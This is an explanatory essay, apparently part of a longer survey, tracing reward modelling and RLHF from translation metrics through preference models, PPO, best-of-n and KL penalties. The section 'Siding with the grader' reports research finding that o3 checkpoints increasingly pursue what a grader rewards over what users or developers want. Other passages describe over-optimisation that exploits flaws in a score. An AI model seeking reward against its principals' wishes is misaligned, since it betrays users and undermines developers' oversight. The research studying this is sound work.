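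Much of the information a reward model uses probably comes from the pretrained network. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, froze various models and trained a simple classifier on the list of numbers each produced at the last token. The classifier judged whether a response was harmful with 80.4% accuracy using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had not been trained as a reward model, and with 86.5% and 90.9% accuracy using two reward models built on Llama 3.1. But an "Instruct" model has already been through later training stages, so its accuracy can't be attributed to pretraining alone. The paper's averages for six qualities are harder to interpret. Five of the reward models have exactly the same score for complexity, 90.9%, probably because the classifier gave every response the more common label.

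### When ranking beats imitation

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic asked when training a model to score texts is worthwhile, since fine-tuning a language model on good examples is simpler. They tested seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the paper, had also co-written Christiano's games paper and Ziegler's 2019 paper.

The imitation model was a language model trained on the better text in each pair with the ordinary next-token loss. Its choice was whichever text had the higher average log-probability per token. The preference model had an added output layer that produced a single number, and it was trained on both texts with the pairwise logistic loss. The paper cites Christiano's games paper for this loss.

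Preference models were much more accurate than imitation on all three of Askell and colleagues' ranked tasks, in which texts can be better or worse by degrees. These tasks were judging the summaries that Stiennon's team had collected, choosing the most sensible continuation of an event, and deciding which of two situations is more pleasant. The advantage tended to grow with model size. On binary tasks, where an answer is either right or wrong, the two methods had similar accuracy at every size. These tasks included predicting the last word of a passage and judging whether an action is morally acceptable.

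The largest binary experiment used about 500,000 Python functions that came with automatic tests. The team had its models write eight new versions of each function and ran the tests to see which worked. It then trained one model to imitate the working code and another to prefer working code to broken code. For functions that neither model had trained on, the team generated 100 versions, had each model rank them, and checked how often its top choice worked. The preference model's top choice did not work much more often than the imitation model's.

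Askell and colleagues found the result for ranked data fairly intuitive. Someone who trains by imitation has to use either only the best examples, which are few, or many lower-quality examples, which the model then copies. A preference model can learn from mediocre texts without learning to write like them.

The binary result is less certain. Askell and colleagues point to similar experiments on mathematics problems, in which training a model to recognise correct solutions benefited more from extra data than training it to imitate them. Those experiments used only thousands of problems, whereas Anthropic's models had already trained on millions of Python files and were good at imitating code from the start. The two kinds of task also overlap, as the team acknowledged. Code either passes its tests or fails, but it can also be more or less elegant.

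### Pretraining on votes and reverted edits

Human comparisons are expensive, so Askell and colleagues looked for a cheap partial substitute. They added a stage between language model pretraining and fine-tuning on human labels, in which the model learned from public data that already contained preferences of a kind.

| Source | Better text | Worse text | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | The higher-scoring answer | Another answer to the same question | 5.8 million |
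| Reddit | A thread ending in the comment with more upvotes | The same thread ending in a different comment | 1.1 million |
| Wikipedia | A section after an editor reversed suspected vandalism | The same section before the reversal | 1.4 million |

On Stack Exchange, an answer's score was the base-2 logarithm of one plus its upvotes, rounded, with an extra point if the asker had accepted it. An accepted answer with seven upvotes scored 4, and an unaccepted answer with one upvote scored 1. The logarithm stops a few very popular answers from dominating.

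The team then fine-tuned the models on each of seven sets of comparisons, including Stiennon's summaries. With only 500 pairs for fine-tuning, the extra stage clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters but did not help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, though less. Public data could help even when it differed from the final task, as when training on Stack Exchange answers helped a model judge summaries.

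One detail that made a large difference was converting each ranked pair into two right-or-wrong questions. If A was better than B, the model learned to score A higher with the label "GOOD" than with "BAD", and B higher with "BAD" than with "GOOD". Compared with training on the original pairs, this raised accuracy by about 5 points after fine-tuning on 500 pairs and about 2 points after fine-tuning on 5,000.

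This surprised some of the team, because the models' final task was to rank texts. Their explanation is that a model trained on rankings learns a detailed order of quality, which it has to unlearn if the final task ranks texts differently. Good-or-bad labels teach it which features matter without teaching such a rigid order.

One test of this idea used an artificial language of 676 symbols with a random ranking. Models trained first on a scrambled version of the ranking and then on the correct one. The more scrambled the first ranking was, the more slowly the model learned the second, and after heavy scrambling it did worse than a model trained only on the correct ranking. A model that had first learned only which symbols were in the top half did about as well as one trained first on a moderately scrambled ranking. Good-or-bad labels are therefore a safe choice when nobody knows how well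 the public data matches the task, but the original ranking is better if the match is close.

The other detail was to keep training the network as a language model. The team added the next-token loss on the better text to the preference loss:

total loss = preference loss + next-token loss on the better text

The preference loss alone helped when there were few human labels, but with more labels the model did worse than it would have without the extra stage. The next-token loss alone made almost no difference, but combining the two losses consistently helped. Askell and colleagues suspected that a model trained only on preferences picks up superficial clues, such as length or the frequency of certain words, and that predicting text forces it to keep using what it knows about language.

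Radford and colleagues added a next-token loss to their fine-tuning in 2018, with half the weight of the main loss. It tended to help on large datasets but not on small ones, and their average score was slightly higher without it (75.0 against 74.7). It is plausible that Askell and colleagues borrowed the idea, since they cite the 2018 paper as a precursor of their language models, but they name no source for adding the loss.

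The team also tried a version that needed no votes. It kept the better text in each Reddit pair and replaced the other with text from a language model, so the reward model learned to prefer human writing. This worked better than the usual pairs for judging continuations of events and somewhat better for judging summaries. But both test sets contain a lot of machine-written text, which may have given this version an advantage.

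### Looking for scaling laws in preferences

Jared Kaplan, who led Anthropic's project with Askell, had been the first author of a 2020 paper on scaling laws for language models. It reported that cross-entropy loss falls as a power law when the model, the data or the amount of computing grows. Under a power law, every doubling of the data cuts the loss by the same percentage, so developers can roughly predict a larger model's loss.

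In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, looked for the same pattern in preference data, citing the 2020 language modelling paper as their motivation. They asked whether preference training keeps improving with more data, whereas Askell's team had mainly studied how much it helps when human labels are scarce.

They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three websites. Training on Stack Exchange pairs gave 84.4% accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of test comparisons for reward models, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora, another question-and-answer site. Pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3%, so a lot of what the model learned was not specific to one subject. They then gathered about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange and trained Qwen2.5 models with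 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using each pair once.

| Tests | What the model has to do | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Reject well-written responses that contain errors, miss the point or are incomplete | Loss fell at all three sizes |
| Objective | Prefer correct answers in coding, mathematics, factual knowledge and following instructions | 72 billion: loss fell on all six tests. 7 billion: fell slightly on two and rose on harder ones. 1.5 billion: no improvement |
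| Subjective | Agree with chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | No downward trend at any size, and sometimes a rise |

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the subjective result to style. Early in training, their models relied heavily on length. A model picked the answer forum users had preferred 82% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. With more training, accuracy rose where users had preferred the shorter answer and held steady where they had preferred the longer one. If chatbot users and GPT-4 tend to favour long, heavily formatted responses, a model that relies less on length will agree with them less often.

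Style can't explain everything, though. After the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the largest model generally did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on these tests, but more training data still didn't help. They suspect that forum users' and annotators' tastes also conflict in ways they didn't measure.

They also report a "moment of epiphany" in the largest model, when its training loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. They suggest that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. However, they show the drop in only one run, and a change in the data at that point might produce a similar curve.

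The trained models were more useful as a starting point for fine-tuning. The table gives the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning on a small and a large set of comparisons, with and without the Stack Exchange stage.

| Test | 7,000 pairs, without | 7,000 pairs, with | 800,000 pairs, without | 800,000 pairs, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct mathematics answers | 69.9% | 77.2% | 79.4% | 83.0% |
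| Correct code | 60.8% | 69.3% | 72.2% | 73.5% |
| Chatbot users' choices | 64.8% | 66.7% | 68.1% | 68.9% |
| Harmlessness | 69.4% | 70.3% | 60.5% | 60.0% |

As in Anthropic's experiments, the benefit was usually smaller when there was more data for fine-tuning. (The paper reports relative gains, so it gives the rise from 69.9% to 77.2% as 10.3%.) Alibaba's team also used the reward model in RLHF. The tuned language model's score on an internal coding test rose from 56.6 to 64.5, and its score on open-ended questions from 70.3 to 71.4.

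A program can often check mathematics or code directly, as Wang and colleagues point out, so reward models matter most for subjective qualities. For those qualities, the loss did not fall with more data. The researchers think better ways of collecting judgements would help more than further scaling. However, their 15 million pairs contain only about 30 billion tokens, whereas language models train on trillions, so the search for scaling laws in preferences is still at an early stage.

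Since then, researchers have mostly tried to do without votes as well. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) trains a network to recognise differences between policies' outputs, and reports scaling laws for this task. *GRAM* (2025) also starts with unlabelled data, though far less than language model pretraining uses. Its successor, *GRAM-R²* (2025), has a model label new data and then trains on those labels.

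*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an even simpler method, which it credits to Fan and others. They take a passage from the web and treat its real continuation as the preferred response and the continuations of other passages as the rejected ones. The method resembles Anthropic's experiment with human and machine text, and it brings reward learning very close to ordinary language modelling because the reward model learns to recognise what comes next. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), however, still infers preferences between stories from Reddit votes.

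### Values that come with the base model

A reward model's performance also depends on which language model it started from. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that reward models trained on the same small dataset differed greatly in performance when they started from different language models. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), a reward model that started from the purely pretrained version of Llama 8B did worse than those that started from further-trained versions. However, the first paper found that RLHF and similar methods made a language model a worse starting point for judging reasoning.

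Those papers measured accuracy, while *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined values. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers had used two reward models to score every token in the models' vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The same developer had trained both models on the same preference data, but one started from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom".

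To check whether this was a fluke, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models with 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They used a word list that psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "ability", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family". When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing.

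The effect sizes, measured as Cohen's d, were 0.40 to 0.43, so the two groups' averages differed by about 0.4 times the typical spread within a group. Researchers usually call this a medium-sized effect. If the ranks follow a bell curve, a random rank from the group with the higher average would exceed a random rank from the other group about 61% of the time. The difference also appeared among the ten highest-scoring tokens, which included an average of five communion words and no agency words in Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 in Llama-based models.

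A second word list, for moral concepts such as care, loyalty and authority, gave less clear results. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher as answers to both the positive and the negative questions, so they may favour those words whatever the question.

Christian and colleagues then traced the difference to the language models. They asked Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B the same questions and measured the probabilities each model gave to 82 nouns from the list. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions. When the researchers treated differences in log-probability as an implicit reward, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" for Llama relative to Gemma in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models.

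The team trained its own reward models from the two instruction-tuned models, with identical data and settings, to measure how far preference data could reduce the difference. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference was largest at the first measurement, after 1,000 training steps. It shrank until about a third of the way through training and then stayed roughly constant. In separate runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, the difference was smaller with more data, but removing most of it took about 100,000 comparisons, more than Stiennon's team had collected.

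Even 100,000 comparisons may not be enough in other cases. A reward model that started from Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and the gap between it and the other two did not close in any run. A published pair of reward models based on Gemma and Llama still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had kept the language model's output layer and trained the network to preserve its ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its values. That would be a drawback of an otherwise useful method, because Askell and colleagues had found that continued language modelling makes preference training work better.

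These values may be less persistent than the experiments suggest. Christian and colleagues trained their reward models with LoRA, which saves computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. Fine-tuning all the weights might remove more of the difference. One-word answers to grand questions are also unlike most preference data, so training on that data may do little to change how a reward model scores "love" or "freedom". However, the earlier study did find similar patterns in answers of several tokens.

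It is also unclear how the values carry over from the language model to the reward model. Developers normally replace the language model's output layer, which produces its probabilities, with a new layer that starts with random weights. The preference for "love" or "freedom" must therefore come from the rest of the network, perhaps because it represents some words in a way that makes them easier to connect with "good". Christian and colleagues leave the mechanism as an open question.

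## Optimising a model against a score

A reward model only produces scores. To improve a language model's writing, developers have to use those scores to train the model or to choose among its outputs. Translation and summarisation researchers had done both with BLEU and ROUGE, and by 2017 they had found that a system's score could rise while its writing got worse.

### Two faults in next-word training

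In 2015, neural translation systems normally learned only to predict the next word. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) criticised this approach in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* because a system learned to predict each word from words that a person wrote, but in use had to predict it from words it had just generated. One early mistake gives the system a beginning unlike anything in its training data, which makes further mistakes more likely. They called this problem exposure bias.

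Ranzato and colleagues objected in 2015 that the training loss applies to single words, while researchers judged the finished text by BLEU or ROUGE. A year later, Google's translation researchers added that next-word training never includes a wrong translation, so the system doesn't learn to rank a slightly clumsy one above a hopeless one. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI made a similar complaint in 2020 in their work on summarisation. They wrote that likelihood doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a slightly inexact synonym, and that it pushes the model to imitate the bad examples in its data along with the good ones.

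A simple way to reduce exposure bias is to feed the model some of its own words during training and keep the human text as the target. Ranzato and colleagues point out that the target word may then not fit the words before it. Suppose the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". The fifth word of the human sentence is "walk", so the model learns to write "walk" a second time.

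### The expected score and its gradient

The more thorough cure is to let the model write a whole text, score it, and train the model to raise its average score:

expected score = the sum over all texts y of P(y | x) × r(x, y)

Here x is the input, P(y | x) is the probability that the model generates y given x, and r is the score, which may be BLEU, ROUGE or the output of a reward model. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) start from the same objective.

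BLEU changes in jumps as a model's parameters change, so gradient descent could not tune translation systems on it directly. The expected score changes smoothly, because each text's score is fixed and only the probabilities change. But the expected score is a sum over every possible text, and there are too many to add up. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^80 possible texts of 20 words.

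REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets round this. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so the gradient of the sum is an average over texts drawn from the model, and a sample is enough to estimate it. For each sampled text, the update is proportional to

(r(x, y) − b) × the gradient of ln P(y | x)

The baseline b is the expected score for that input. Subtracting it makes individual updates less erratic without changing the average update. Since −ln P(y | x) is the ordinary cross-entropy loss summed over the text, REINFORCE amounts to next-word training on the model's own output. The training is stronger the further the text scored above b, and it makes the text less likely if the score was below b.

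Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, give a small example with three candidate translations and four models. (They use losses, which are the scores below with a minus sign.)

| | Score | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of candidate A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Probability of candidate B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
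| Probability of candidate C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Expected score | | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

Model 1 gives the highest probability to the worst candidate. Suppose the baseline is the model's expected score, 0.50. If the model samples A, the update has a weight of 0.5 and raises A's probability. If it samples B, the weight is −0.2 and B's probability falls. Sampling C changes nothing. With no baseline, every update would raise the probability of the sampled candidate, even if it was B, and A would become more probable than the others only over many samples.

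### Two routes to the same objective

Ranzato's team at Facebook found that REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method, failed when the model started from random weights. An untrained model had a perplexity of about 10,000, the size of its vocabulary, compared with about 50 for a trained one, and it almost never produced a sentence worth rewarding. The team therefore began with ordinary next-word training. It then applied REINFORCE to the last two or three words of each sentence and extended it a few words at a time until it covered the whole text.

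This procedure, MIXER, raised BLEU from 17.7 to 20.7 for German-to-English translation, and raised ROUGE-2, which is based on word pairs, from 13.0 to 16.2 for headlines. The gains depended on the measure used in training. The headline model trained on ROUGE scored 5.8 on BLEU, below the 8.2 of the model without this training. A model trained on BLEU scored 9.3.

Shen's team, mostly at Tsinghua University and Baidu, arrived at the same objective a month later while working on translation. Their method, minimum risk training, samples up to 100 translations of each sentence, drops duplicates and adds the human translation. It raises each translation's probability to the power 0.005, rescales the results to sum to one, and computes the expected loss over this set exactly. The small exponent nearly levels the probabilities, so a translation a thousand times as probable as another gets only about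 3.5% more weight. Using an exponent of 0.1 instead made BLEU drop sharply.

Shen and colleagues trace their translation method to earlier work in statistical translation, beginning with Och's 2003 paper on minimum error rate training, and say that his smoothed error count directly inspired the exponent. They replaced the older n-best list with random samples because sampling is easier to program and runs faster on graphics processors.

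### Higher scores, mixed verdicts

Google's researchers tried the approach at a much larger scale in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). They trained a model on next-word prediction until it stopped improving, then refined it on a sentence-level variant of BLEU. For each sentence, they sampled 15 translations and used the average score as the baseline. They also kept a small weight on the next-word loss to stabilise training.

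In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) used ROUGE-L as the reward for news summaries. Their model writes two summaries of each article, one by sampling and one by always taking the most probable word, and the second summary's score is the baseline for the first. All three teams asked people to judge the results.

| Training | Automatic score | Human judgement |
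|---|---|---|
| Shen: Chinese to English, BLEU | Up 5.2 to 7.2 BLEU points | Better for about 54% of 100 sentences, worse for about 23% |
| Google: English to French, with some next-word loss | BLEU 40.35 to 41.16 | 4.46 to 4.44 out of 6 |
| Paulus: ROUGE-L only | ROUGE-L 35.49 to 39.08 | Readability 6.76 to 4.18 out of 10, relevance 7.14 to 6.32 |
| Paulus: ROUGE-L with some next-word loss | ROUGE-L 35.49 to 36.90 | Readability 6.76 to 7.04, relevance 7.14 to 7.45 |

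Google's researchers offered several explanations for their flat result. They had tested only 500 sentences, the gain in BLEU was small, and BLEU may not match what readers notice. They left the refinement out of their experiments on Google's production data because they doubted that it improved anything except BLEU.

Paulus's summaries failed more visibly. One, about the racing driver Jenson Button, starts sensibly but breaks down into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words, while a complete and fairly readable summary from the model without reinforcement learning scored 41.6. ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, so a few stray words at the end can probably add matches with little penalty. When the team tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

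A larger gain in the automatic score didn't guarantee better writing. Paulus's model trained only to maximise ROUGE gained 3.6 points and became much harder to read. A model's starting quality may matter more than the size of its gain. On one of its five test sets, Shen's system began below an older phrase-based one, so it probably had plenty of faults that lowered its BLEU score and that readers would notice. Google's system already scored 4.46 at the start, on a scale where human translations scored 4.82. In Paulus's experiment, the mixed objective restored readability because the next-word loss pulls the model towards fluent text, as the KL penalty does in RLHF.

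### Choosing from a list

Scores can also improve a model's output without changing the model. Speech and translation systems had long produced n-best lists of candidate outputs, and a second model could reorder a list using information that was awkward to use during word-by-word generation. Michael Collins did this for parsing, the analysis of sentence structure, in *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing* (2000). His second model combined the original parser's probability with a very large number of features of the finished parse tree. Libin Shen, Anoop Sarkar and Franz Och applied reranking to translation in *Discriminative Reranking for Machine Translation* (2004), training a reranker to separate the better translations on each list from the worse ones.

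Best-of-n sampling with a reward model works like n-best reranking. The language model writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The candidates are random samples, whereas an n-best list holds the most probable outputs, which often differ by only a word or two. The reward model is also trained on people's choices instead of reference texts. Stiennon and colleagues call best-of-n a simple alternative to reinforcement learning and name no source for it. Despite its close resemblance to reranking, the record supports only the conclusion that it arose separately.

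There is a neat formula for how far best-of-n moves from the original model. Let u be the share of the model's output that a given response beats on reward. For a single sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, its density is n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of ln(n × u^(n−1)) over best-of-n responses, and ln u averages −1/n there, so

KL(best-of-n ‖ original) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

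For 16 samples this comes to 1.84 nats. Strictly, the formula is an upper bound, because a language model can write the same text twice. (A model that always gave the same answer would not move at all, however large n was.)

The divergence grows so slowly that best-of-n is a mild form of optimisation, and even 512 samples give only 5.2 nats. Stiennon's team tuned its final models by reinforcement learning, which moved them 14 and 18 nats from their starting points. Reaching 14 nats by best-of-n would take more than three million samples per post. When the team compared the two methods at the same average reward, labellers found the summaries about equally good, though the model tuned by reinforcement learning had moved further, so some of that distance did not improve the summaries.

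### PPO

OpenAI's teams did their reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which John Schulman and others at OpenAI published in 2017. REINFORCE uses each batch of samples for one update and then throws it away. PPO makes several updates from one batch, and Ziegler's team went over each batch four times. After the first update, the samples come from a slightly outdated policy. PPO corrects for this with the ratio u of a token's new probability to its old one, and limits how much any sample can matter:

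PPO objective = the smaller of u × A and clip(u, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A

A is the advantage, which is how much better the result was than expected, and "clip" holds u between the two limits. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive. Making the token more likely then raises the objective only until the token's probability has risen by 20%. With a negative advantage, making the token less likely stops raising the objective after a fall of 20%.

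A second network, the value function, predicts the expected result, as the critic did in Nguyen's translation experiments. Ziegler's team had it share parameters with the policy. Stiennon and colleagues used separate networks, so that early errors in the value function could not damage the pretrained policy, and initialised the value function from the reward model. This worked better but used more memory.

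PPO is a documented borrowing from reinforcement learning, and Ziegler and colleagues also reused a published implementation of it. Ranzato's team took the simpler REINFORCE algorithm from Williams, and PPO descends from the same family, so the two lines of work share a source. The origin of scoring whole texts is less clear. Both OpenAI papers cite Ranzato, Google's system and Paulus as earlier examples of reinforcement learning on automatic scores, but neither names them as the source of the objective. Their influence is plausible but undocumented. The same is true of the practice of starting from a model with ordinary supervised training, which Ranzato's team had found essential.

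OpenAI might have done as well with a method from translation. *MAD for Robust Reinforcement Learning in Machine Translation* (Donato, Yu and colleagues, 2022) compared the main algorithms on nine translation tasks, with BLEU as the reward. For each task, every run started from the same next-word model. The table gives average BLEU, first when the system always takes the most probable next word and then with beam search, which keeps several partial translations at each step.

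| Method | Most probable word | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word training only | 25.9 | 26.9 |
| REINFORCE | 25.8 | 26.9 |
| PPO | 26.4 | 27.1 |
| Minimum risk training | 26.8 | 27.7 |
| MAD (the team's own method) | 27.8 | 28.2 |

In Donato and colleagues' experiments, minimum risk training, then seven years old, beat PPO on average. The ranking may not hold for reward models, since the experiments used BLEU as both the reward and the test. MAD's advantage comes partly from how it handles hard sentences. A hard sentence gets low scores whatever the system writes, so comparing scores across a whole batch mostly penalises the system for being given hard sentences. Donato and colleagues instead sampled 12 translations of each sentence and standardised the scores within that group. GRPO, an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024 for training models to reason, also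 standardises rewards within a group of responses to one prompt.

### What feedback did for summaries

The 2020 summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues is the clearest early evidence that a learned reward could work where BLEU and ROUGE had given disappointing results. Labellers compared each model's summaries with the ones Reddit users had written. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model tuned on human feedback 61% of the time, and those of a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, 43% of the time.

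The tuned models wrote longer summaries, and for the 6.7-billion-parameter models, differences in length explained about a third of the gap between the feedback-trained and imitation-trained models. The tuned model of that size still did better than the imitation-trained one at every length. Labellers gave 45% of its summaries the top score of 7 for overall quality, compared with 20% of the imitation-trained model's summaries and 23% of those written by Reddit users. The tuned model improved most in how much of the important information its summaries covered.

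The comparison omits an obvious alternative, which is to have labellers spend the same hours writing excellent summaries for a model to imitate. The researchers say they could not afford to test this. Reinforcement learning also took a lot of compute, about 320 GPU-days for the larger model.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" tested its reward models directly against ROUGE. It drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from the 1.3-billion-parameter imitation model and picked the best according to ROUGE or one of three reward models. Labellers then compared the chosen summaries with the human ones. Choosing by ROUGE stopped helping sooner, and its best result was well below that of any reward model. ROUGE did worse despite using a human summary for comparison, which the reward models did not have.

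ROUGE also became less informative as the models improved. It matched labellers' preferences in about 57% of comparisons between the imitation models' summaries, but in only about 50% for the tuned model, which is no better than chance. The tuned models also scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the imitation models, so judging by ROUGE alone, human feedback would have appeared to make the summaries worse.

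### Too much of a good score

A learned reward, like ROUGE, can stop tracking summary quality if a model is optimised against it too strongly. Stiennon and colleagues tuned a series of policies against an earlier reward model, using progressively weaker KL penalties. Labellers preferred the summaries after light optimisation, but with further optimisation their actual preference fell while the predicted preference kept rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues note that it also happens with ROUGE and cite Paulus, so on this point at least they explicitly connected reward learning with the older work.

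A reward model is accurate only for the kinds of text that people have compared. The smaller of Stiennon's final reward models, for instance, gave higher scores to summaries that ended by asking for advice, as many Reddit posts do. On a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and want no advice, about two thirds of the time it scored the human summary higher when "What should I do?" was added to the end. An optimiser that tries enough texts will find quirks like this. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) used this tendency to study automatic metrics by training translation systems on them.

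Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Asking people to judge every policy would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled the comparisons, smaller proxy models learned from its labels, and the researchers optimised against the proxies and watched the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted

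best-of-n: gold reward gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. In the best-of-n formula the gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The team also varied the number of comparisons but found no clean rule for how it changed the curves.

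In September 2026, three researchers at MIT proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They treat the task as picking a winner from a crowd. Suppose the true rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve with spread σ. The best of n random responses then averages roughly σ × √(2 ln n) above the mean when n is large, and its KL divergence is close to ln n, which gives the square-root rise that Gao's team had seen. The number of comparisons, M, sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about any others. If only a fraction p of responses suits a given prompt, a policy can do no better than to choose the best of about 2pM. With K as the limit on KL divergence, the two limits together give

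gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

So developers should let the policy move further as they collect more comparisons, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number collected. The bound levels off and doesn't fall, so it describes how much there is to gain, but the decline has to be measured by experiment.

The MIT team tested the dependence on M using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, let the proxy choose the best of n, and recorded the highest gold score at any n. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

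Plain ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better than √(ln M) when the team made the labels noisy. The square root had a clearer advantage for the two larger proxies with clean labels. The evidence that returns diminish very steeply is therefore strong, but the exact form is less certain. If √(ln M) is right and p is ignored, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by about 40%, and doubling a collection the size of Stiennon's adds about 3%.

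The experiments are not yet enough to guide practice. No person judged the responses, and the team selected or reweighted existing responses without training a policy. It also found each peak using the gold model, which a developer doesn't have. Because the team always used 300 comparisons per prompt, a larger M also meant more prompts, from 2 up to 1,000, and some of the gain may have come from the wider range of prompts.

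### Siding with the grader

Training favours whatever scores well, including outputs that score well only because the score is flawed, so a model can over-optimise without any idea of what a grader is. A more capable model might also learn to work out what its grader will reward and produce that, even when its users or developers want something else. Researchers call this reward-seeking.

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, tested for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run and taught each version that its grader would reward one behaviour while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose the behaviour they had been taught the grader would reward.

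In ordinary training the two goals mostly coincide, so a high score can't show which one a model is following. The experiment is informative because it separates them by hand. However, it covers only one run, without safety training, so it doesn't establish how often released models behave this way.

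## Keeping the tuned model close to the original language model

Over-optimisation sets in as the policy moves away from the kinds of text that people compared. Developers usually counter it with a penalty that grows with the policy's distance from the reference model. A short formula gives the best possible policy under this penalty, and speech recognition researchers used the same formula to build language models in the 1990s. OpenAI's team, however, took the penalty from control theory, through earlier work on a program that composed melodies.

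### The best policy under the penalty

For any one prompt, the aim is to find the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The training program applies the penalty to one response at a time. In the version that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019, a response y earns

r(y) − β × ln[policy(y) / reference(y)]

If β is 0.1 and the policy is a hundred times as likely as the reference model to produce a response, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46 points. A response that the policy is less likely to produce than the reference model gets a bonus.

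The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by an exponential of its reward:

best(y) = reference(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the total of these products over all responses, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β × ln[best(y) / reference(y)] + β × ln Z

With this expression in place of the reward, the reference model cancels out of the objective, which becomes

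β × ln Z − β × KL(policy ‖ best)

The first term is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when the policy equals "best". Dymetman (2026) derived this result without calculus in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, as one of several consequences of a single equation about KL divergences.

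Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

| | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

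When β is 1, the objective is 0.77 for the best policy, 0.50 for the reference model and −0.30 for a policy that always gives C, the highest-scoring response. Always giving C is therefore worse than not training at all. When β is 0.1, the best policy gives C 99.99% of the time.

If the rewards come from a Bradley-Terry model and have not been rescaled, the formula combines the reference model's odds with people's preference odds. In the reference model, the odds of C against A are 1 to 6. The two-point gap in reward means that people prefer C to A by odds of 7.4 to 1. With β at 1, the best policy's odds are the product of the two, so C is about 1.2 times as probable as A. With β at 0.5, the preference odds are squared before multiplying, and C becomes about nine times as probable.

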